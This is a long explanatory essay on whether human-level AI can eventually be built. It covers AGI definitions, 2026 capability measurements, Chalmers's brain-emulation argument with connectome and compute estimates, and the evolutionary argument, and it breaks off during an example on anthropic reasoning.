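# Whether human-level artificial intelligence can eventually be built, and what building it would teach about the human mind

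## What "human-level", "possible" and "eventually" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a machine that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it, however it works internally. Cognitive work includes reasoning, planning, learning, using language and making sense of sights and sounds. For decades people have argued over whether anyone could ever build such a machine, even over centuries, and whether building it would explain how human minds work.

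The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about automated warfare, and its meaning has drifted since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares several definitions. Gubrud meant systems that match the brain in complexity and speed and can be used in place of people in industry or war. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "Emerging" (level with unskilled people) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), on which ChatGPT already counted as an emerging AGI.

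### Human-level, human-like and conscious

Human-like AI is a machine whose internal processes, and not only its results, resemble those of human cognition. A calculator and a schoolchild both find that 12 times 13 is 156, but the child recalls a times table and carries digits, while the calculator switches circuits in binary. The calculator is above human level at arithmetic but not at all human-like. In theory, a machine could surpass people at everything they do and still not be human-like.

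In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in early 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the extreme example of a giant look-up table that lists a good reply to every conversation anyone could type. The table would pass any typed test, but Maudlin holds that people would call only its writers intelligent, not the table itself. He concludes that intelligence depends on how the output is produced. He may well be right about the word "intelligence", but whether a machine could match people's work is a separate question, and the table would match their typed work.

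A conscious AI would be a machine that has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. The definition of human-level AI does not mention experience. Whether a machine that did everything people do would have to be conscious is a separate, disputed question.

The distinctions matter because a human-level machine that worked nothing like a person would show that people can build human-level AI, but it might teach very little about the human mind.

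### Three senses of "possible"

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Human-level AI is possible in principle if it is both. It is practically possible, or feasible, if a civilisation could also have the resources, knowledge and time to build it.

Maudlin's table shows how much these can differ. Its description contains no contradiction, but for a keyboard with 30 keys and conversations of 1,000 keystrokes, the table needs 30<sup>1000</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>. That is far too many to store in the observable universe, which holds something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin calls this beside the point because his argument is about concepts, but it is decisive for anyone trying to build the table. Each extra keystroke multiplies the number of entries by 30. Computer scientists call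 a problem intractable when the resources needed to solve it grow too fast with its size, as they do here. Some of the best arguments against human-level AI are claims of intractability, which more time and money would not overcome.

What is feasible also depends on the date. A trip to the Moon broke no law of physics in 1800, but nobody alive then could have made one. "Eventually" therefore needs a time span, and about a century to several centuries is reasonable. That is long enough that the limits of today's chips and budgets matter little, but it still excludes arguments that rely on infinite time. Even a feasible machine might never be built, because a catastrophe or a decision not to build it could prevent it. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters.

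### Computation, networks and training

A computation is a procedure that turns symbols into other symbols by fixed rules, with no step left to judgement, as in long multiplication on paper. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing reduced the idea to an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. For a given state of the machine and symbol on the tape, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to go into next.

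The machine needs very few rules to add one to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. For example, it turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Turing showed that a single machine of this type can do the work of all the others. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, explains that this universal machine can imitate another machine if it is given the inputs the other machine would get, plus one that encodes the other machine. An ordinary computer can run any program you load for the same reason. But Easwaran cautions that the universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If acting intelligently includes acting in time, the slow copy may be a good deal less intelligent than the original, so universal computation does not automatically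 give you universal intelligence.

The Church–Turing thesis, named partly after the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a step-by-step method with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove it outright, because "step-by-step method" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that Church, Turing and others started from very different definitions and arrived at exactly the same set of calculable functions. The thesis covers only rule-following calculation, though people often take it to cover more. It would take a further argument to show that a computer could imitate everything brains do.

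Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Training means finding good weights. Engineers run the network on an example, compute an error $L$ that measures how far its output was from the desired one, and change each weight $w$ slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, usually with further training afterwards on instructions and tasks.

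Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, which sets its weights, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network answers. Running the network still takes only multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, so it is a computation in Turing's sense, and any limit on what Turing machines can do also applies to neural networks in digital computers.

Computationalism is the thesis that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. This thesis alone does not settle whether human-level AI can be built. Someone who rejects it could still expect computers to match human work by other means, as calculators do. It is also possible to accept the thesis but think that the particular computation in our heads is intractable to find.

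### Where AI stands in late 2026

The time horizon is a widely shared measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. These figures come mostly from software tasks, so they don't directly measure ability in nursing or diplomacy.

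On 20 November, METR staff published new measurements using harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Models do less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR also concluded that AI progress at Anthropic is now very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly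 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

The answer depends heavily on the definition, as OpenAI's Astra alone shows. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 in September 2026 and as GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, sets a demanding standard. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system that clearly falls short in one occupation therefore fails the standard, and there is unusually good data on one occupation, AI research at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between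 March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. These rates predate GPT-6.2 and are rising fast, but they are so far below what the standard requires that Astra almost certainly fails it.

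The newer version probably has not closed the gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts (International Business Times, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which is a large part of most jobs. Ramez Naam argues more generally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the labs' records of real work show far shorter horizons than benchmarks do, and that the gap is growing.

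*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a psychometric definition, based on mental abilities rather than jobs. It counts a system as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, to split intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each. It leaves out physical skills. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain it.

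Those scores stop at GPT-5, so Astra's has to be a matter of inference. Suppose, generously, that it would now get full marks in nine domains and still get zero for memory storage. Its score would be 90%, and AGI on this definition is 100%. Whether 90% is "nearly there" depends on how you average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that in people an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs the whole, and it varies an exponent $p$ in the aggregation. With a standard power mean over ten domain scores $x_i$ between 0 and 1,

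$$M_p = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 90% for the imagined Astra. As $p$ falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The same profile can therefore be almost human or nowhere near, depending on the exponent, and no experiment on Astra could show which exponent is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether performing on request is enough or whether the system must act on its own initiative.

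The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current LLMs already are AGI. They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and reject demands they consider unfair. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability, because no individual person has to show these things. Nor does it require a human-like architecture, which is only one kind. They group the evidence into tiers, with adequate conversation at the bottom, olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving above it, and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make, at the top. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, passed for human 73% of the time in a Turing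 test, in which judges chat by text and guess who is the person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra easily meets the standard set by Chen and his colleagues.

The argument is weakest where the later replies are inconsistent with the opening definition. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, notices that the four define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the objection about bodies as biased towards humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, a system that can't do it lacks an ability the definition includes. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, and they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not affect his intelligence. But it is hard to count all the research tasks that OpenAI's agents still fail as exceptions too. Chen and his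 colleagues make a good case that LLMs have a kind of general intelligence. But if "human-level" means matching people in both the range and the quality of their work, AI had not reached that level by November 2026.

### Humans are not fully general either

Requiring complete generality would disqualify people too. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans are not general by this definition, because machines can learn some things that people cannot, such as telling a person's age and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina.

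His most striking example comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. LeCun is confident that if the fibres were permanently shuffled at random, their owner would never learn to see properly, even if the surgery took place in infancy. The shuffle would not affect a network that connects every input to every unit. This is a thought experiment, but human limits also show up in ordinary puzzles. People are decent at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest one.

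The argument depends on its first premise, which we need not accept. Yampolskiy himself concludes that AGI in his sense is the same as superintelligence, which makes it a poor name for a machine that matches people. A useful lesson is that, in a fair comparison, a machine's failure at a learnable task does not show that it is below human level unless people can do the task.

### Why fast progress leaves the question open

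An impossibility argument applies to every machine of some kind, at any date. If one is sound, machines of that kind will never do some part of human cognitive work, however fast they are improving now. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Moravec expected the peaks to be submerged within half a century. But the water could rise quickly and still stop below a peak, and a time horizon on software tasks that doubles every few months shows only how fast it is rising.

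Anyone who argues that human-level AI is impossible has to say what machines will never be able to do, and the argument is wrong if a machine later does it. If no conceivable performance would count against the argument, it is about consciousness or human-likeness rather than human-level AI.

If there is no sound argument of this kind, including any that shows the problem to be intractable, the remaining disagreement is about how long building human-level AI would take and whether people will choose to do it. Slow and expensive methods that have no chance of succeeding by 2030 might succeed over centuries, but a longer period also leaves more time for wars, collapses and treaties to hinder the work.

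## The argument that the brain is a machine and can be copied

The simplest reason to expect that people could build human-level AI is that a working example already exists. The human brain does everything the machine would have to do, and engineers might be able to copy it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this thought into an argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
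3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail that the copy behaves roughly as the original does. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. This falls short of human-level AI, since an emulated average person could not do everything people can do. But the gap is small, because engineers who could copy one brain could presumably also copy a surgeon's and a physicist's. The defeaters are obstacles such as a war or a ban.

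"Before long" means within centuries, a time frame Chalmers chose to be cautious. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI would more likely than not exist by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine would have to hold that something outside physics acts on neurons, as the philosopher René Descartes thought the soul did. This should leave traces, such as ions crossing a cell membrane when the known forces would keep them in place, but nobody has found any. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that conscious experience is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical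 affects behaviour in a way engineers couldn't reproduce.

The premise also does not imply that the brain is a digital computer or that it runs a program. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that such a brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers could build devices that use the same processes.

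### Can a computer simulate every machine?

Chalmers argues that people will be able to emulate the brain because it is a machine, relying partly on the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a precise and very strong version of this claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This goes well beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only pencil-and-paper methods.

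The principle is a conjecture about physics, so mathematicians cannot prove it from axioms alone. Deutsch pointed out that Newtonian physics would violate it. Positions and speeds in Newtonian physics vary continuously, so describing one exactly can take infinitely many digits, and a Turing machine only ever handles finitely many symbols. He showed that quantum theory, combined with a universal quantum computer, is compatible with the principle. In a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he wrote that he had proved it, but the proof assumes quantum theory, and physicists still have no established quantum theory of gravity. A single natural process whose behaviour no computer could calculate would refute the principle.

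A copy of a brain does not have to be perfect. Neurons are noisy, so a neuron given the same stimulus twice will often respond a little differently. If the errors in a copy were smaller than this noise, the copy would behave in a way the original might have. It would not predict exactly what a particular person will say, but the argument does not require it to.

The computing resources required are a more serious problem, and the principle sets no limit on them. A brain has something like 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, and the resources needed for an exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer grow exponentially with the number of particles. An atom-by-atom copy is therefore intractable, much as Maudlin's table is. The emulation argument works only if a far coarser description, of cells rather than atoms, preserves whatever makes people intelligent.

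Deutsch concludes that AGI must be possible, because a universal computer could do whatever a brain does. But in the same *Aeon* essay, published ten years before ChatGPT, he held that AI researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades, because nobody can explain how people create new explanations. He thought the missing breakthrough was philosophical. He may have been too harsh, but in any case, copying a brain would not require that breakthrough. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity: A Reply* that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, once researchers can experiment on the copy.

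### What a copy needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one. A successful emulation would therefore be human-like as well as human-level.

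To copy a brain, researchers need at least four things. One is the wiring diagram, or connectome, which shows every neuron and every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Mapping it destroys the brain, because researchers have to fix the tissue chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph the slices with an electron microscope, use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and correct the software's mistakes by hand.

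Copying a brain also requires knowing the properties of its cells. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are, but very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Newer methods that swell the tissue and label its proteins may provide this information.

The model must also reproduce how neurons' activity changes over time. Researchers record living neurons, switch some of them on or off with light, and adjust the model until it responds in the same way. Because brains learn, the model's connections must also change with experience. A brain also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, to give it sensory input and receive its commands.

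Nobody knows how detailed a copy of the brain must be. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that ranked eleven levels of detail. The three coarsest treat the brain as a set of functional modules, connected regions or averaged populations of neurons. The fourth is a network of individual neurons that send spikes (brief electrical pulses), and the fifth adds the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell. The remaining levels add the cell's metabolism, its proteins, the states and then the positions of protein complexes, single molecules and finally quantum effects. Most of the experts at their workshop expected the right level to lie between spiking networks and metabolism.

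The computing power needed depends on the level of detail that has to be copied. The roadmap estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second as a spiking network, 10<sup>22</sup> with detailed electrical behaviour, and 10<sup>43</sup> with single molecules. The last figure is probably out of reach for any civilisation. Zanichelli and colleagues still count the choice of level as a central unsolved problem. They list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glia (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) among the features that might matter.

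### How much computation the brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, whether or not it copied the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and finds a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) plausible, where one operation is a single sum or multiplication.

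The range comes mainly from counting the signals that cross synapses. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each one receives on average between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, and a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each spike. Multiplying the low values and then the high values gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}, \qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}.$$

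Carlsmith also checked this by extrapolating to the whole brain from artificial systems that do roughly what the retina or the visual cortex does, which he treats as weak evidence. He then used physics to look for an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the figures assume someone has the right software.

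If Carlsmith is roughly right, hardware is not the obstacle. In 2020 a single $10,000 chip could do 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A cell-by-cell emulation may need more computing power. The website for the emulation report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a requirement of about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The processing figure is doubtful, because the per-neuron processing requirements that the full report gives for mice imply only about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The memory figure is more reliable. A top AI chip in the report has 288 gigabytes, so one emulated human would fill the memory of roughly 3,500 to 10,000 chips. AI companies already run clusters of that size, though moving data between so many chips fast enough would be a serious problem.

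### Worms, flies and mice

The best test of whether people can emulate brains is how far they have got with small ones. The millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after some 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. The best attempt in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, the 2024 model BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the neurons and makes a simulated body zigzag up a chemical gradient.

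The wiring diagram alone was not enough to model the worm's brain. Researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of its neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not flow as the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. None of the models in the survey includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead, and the results imply that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

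Sceptics can fairly ask why anyone expects to copy the human brain's 86 billion neurons after failing to copy the worm's 302. That failure is partly because few people have tried and the tools are new. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Many worm neurons also use graded signals instead of spikes, which makes the worm an awkward model for other animals. These are reasonable explanations, but the worm still shows that a complete wiring diagram can fall far short of determining how a brain behaves.

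Research on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used it to build a model of nearly the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connectome supplied the connections, and separate predictions about each neuron's chemistry determined whether it excites or inhibits others. The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

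The model then agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions, mainly about which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. (Shiu is also an author of the emulation report, which gives this figure.) The model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to force a fit, so the wiring must contain much of the information. But the circuits for feeding and grooming are among the best understood in the fly. Although the model is good for some reflexes, it is still a long way from a copy of a fly. It has no body, no gap junctions and no neuromodulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

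Mouse brains are much harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion.

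### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Human neurons are also larger and have more synapses, so the ratio understates the difference between the two brains.

| | Fruit fly | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,000 | 86 billion | about 600,000 |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100–1,000 trillion | 2–20 million |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 1–1.4 million mm³ | 25–35 million |

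If proofreading grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, a human connectome would take about 20 million person-years to proofread, so software will have to do nearly all of it. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the worm and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the price per neuron would have to fall another 10,000-fold to bring the total below $1 billion.

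Between the worm in 1986 and the fly in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete connectome grew about 460-fold, doubling roughly every 4.3 years. A human brain is about 19 doublings beyond the fly, so at the same pace the first human connectome would arrive around 2107, about 83 years after the fly's. The same calculation using volume instead of neuron count, and including the worm's whole body, gives a little over two centuries. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and AI may well speed up the tracing, but both estimates fit comfortably within "centuries".

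Measuring how neurons behave is probably harder than mapping their wiring. Anatomists can map wiring slowly in dead tissue, but researchers can record neurons' dynamics only while the cells are alive. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and because tissue scatters light, microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this limit to last for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then use those rules to infer the dynamics of larger brains from their structure.

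Nobody knows whether that plan will work. The Swiss Blue Brain Project shows one way it could fail. Its researchers simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but without a connectome they had to infer the wiring, largely from which branches came close to each other. The simulated activity resembled a real rat's in several respects. But many combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance could not show that the mechanism was right. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a separate, stronger claim that nobody could ever obtain a brain's equations and starting state.

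People in the field are more hopeful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as a matter of when rather than if, and probably a few decades away. The institute does this kind of research itself, and "a few decades" seems optimistic when the worm simulation remains unfinished. Chalmers gave a longer timeline when Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of literature and science, objected that the brain might be too complex. He allowed until 2100 to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity well, a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its environment. He admits that this is guesswork. It is sensible if the right level of detail is cells or their basic chemistry, but if intelligence depended on the behaviour of single molecules, three centuries might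 not be nearly enough.

### Would a working copy be human-level AI?

An emulation of a human brain would almost by definition be a human-level AI, since a copy that behaves as a person does can do a person's work. Some philosophers deny that the copy would understand anything or have experiences, but Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone.

There are two practical complications. A copy might be too slow, as Easwaran's point about slow copies implies, and human intelligence depends on bodies and other people as well as brains. Among Chalmers's commentators, Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can add whatever is missing, by giving the emulation a robotic body among other intelligent beings or by simulating its surroundings too. Simulating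 the surroundings would take more computing power, but a rough environment might be good enough, since people can still think in places as plain as a windowless office.

### Prinz's objection

The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts much of the argument but argues that a defeater is likely. He borrows Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that advanced civilisations would run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us would live in one. Prinz reasons that if superintelligent machines are likely, we are probably simulated already, and our creators will probably destroy us before we build a superintelligence that could threaten them.

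Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Scientists often leave a batch of simulations running overnight and then look only at the statistics. Superintelligent scientists might do the same with universes, and they would have little to fear from a world they never looked into. The objection is even weaker against human-level AI, because creators who stepped in just before superintelligence might let human-level machines appear first.

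Prinz also worries that disease, environmental destruction or weapons will wipe out humanity before it builds human-level AI. Chalmers claims only that AI will come if no defeater prevents it. That is a fair defence of his argument, but it leaves open how likely AI is. If the chance of a defeater over three centuries were 40%, the chance of AI by this route could not exceed 60%, however good the rest of the argument was.

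### If the brain is a machine but nobody can copy it

If the brain is a machine but emulation fails, perhaps because the dynamics of a living human brain are too hard to measure, the argument would no longer be a reason to predict AI. But the brain would still be about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter that follows the laws of physics and does the full range of human cognitive work on about as much power as a dim light bulb. As far as anyone knows, those laws apply equally to matter that grew and matter that someone assembled, so human-level AI would still be possible in principle.

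It would not follow that a digital computer could do the brain's work, because that conclusion also requires something like Deutsch's principle. Nor would it follow that building human-level AI is feasible. The Sun is also a machine in Chalmers's sense, and nobody expects to build one. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sun needs an impossible amount of material, while the materials for a brain are cheap and engineers lack the knowledge of how to arrange them. Engineers might also find a different arrangement that does the same work, as they are trying to do by training neural networks, and then they would not need to copy a brain.

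## The argument from evolution

Nobody designed the human brain. It is the result of random variation and natural selection, a process with no plan and no foresight. Engineers do have foresight, so perhaps they can reach the same result faster, without copying a brain at all. Chalmers gives this argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
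3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers then adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, because people would only have to match a process that had no supernatural help and no extraordinary luck. But it also makes the first premise easier to deny, because anyone who thinks evolution needed such help or luck will reject it. He claims only that the argument makes a reasonable initial case.

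*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) had already made a bolder version of the argument. Moravec argued that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft. He thought AI mainly lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

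*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the Stanford AI Lab's archive, doubts that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. The criticism was fair, since today's AI needed both better methods and far more computing power than anyone had in 1976.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* stages a debate in which a sceptic raises an obvious weakness of the flight analogy, asking why engineers should be quick when evolution needed billions of generations to make a bird. Engineers were quick, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. But flight is a favourable example. Evolution also produced living cells from simple chemicals, which chemists have struggled to do for decades.

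### Possible or easy?

The existence of people shows that human-level intelligence is possible in principle. To conclude that engineers will achieve it, you also need to know that it is easy enough to reach. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways to argue for that conclusion from evolution.

One version of the argument holds that if blind evolution could find a design for intelligence without much luck, then good designs are not very rare, and clever engineers should be able to find one too. The other holds that engineers could run an artificial form of evolution on fast enough computers, and intelligence would emerge again.

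The first version of the argument assumes that engineers are good at solving problems of this kind. Evolution cannot support that premise, so it needs separate evidence, and if engineers are good enough, evolution adds little to the argument. The second version relies on a premise about computing power, which people can at least try to calculate. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and this is more difficult to establish than it looks.

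### The observation selection effect

Any evolved being who wonders how often evolution produces intelligence will find that it did so on their own planet, because the planets where it didn't have no one to ask the question. This would be true whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or, because workable designs are extremely rare, on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias in what people observe caused by the conditions needed for anyone to observe it. It's like asking only lottery winners how often people win. So we may learn nothing about how hard it was for people to evolve from the bare fact that they did. If evolution took 10<sup>1000</sup> planets' worth of attempts, no civilisation could repeat the search.

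Whether we can really learn nothing from the fact depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Philosophers have two main rules for this, which conflict. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers.

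Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

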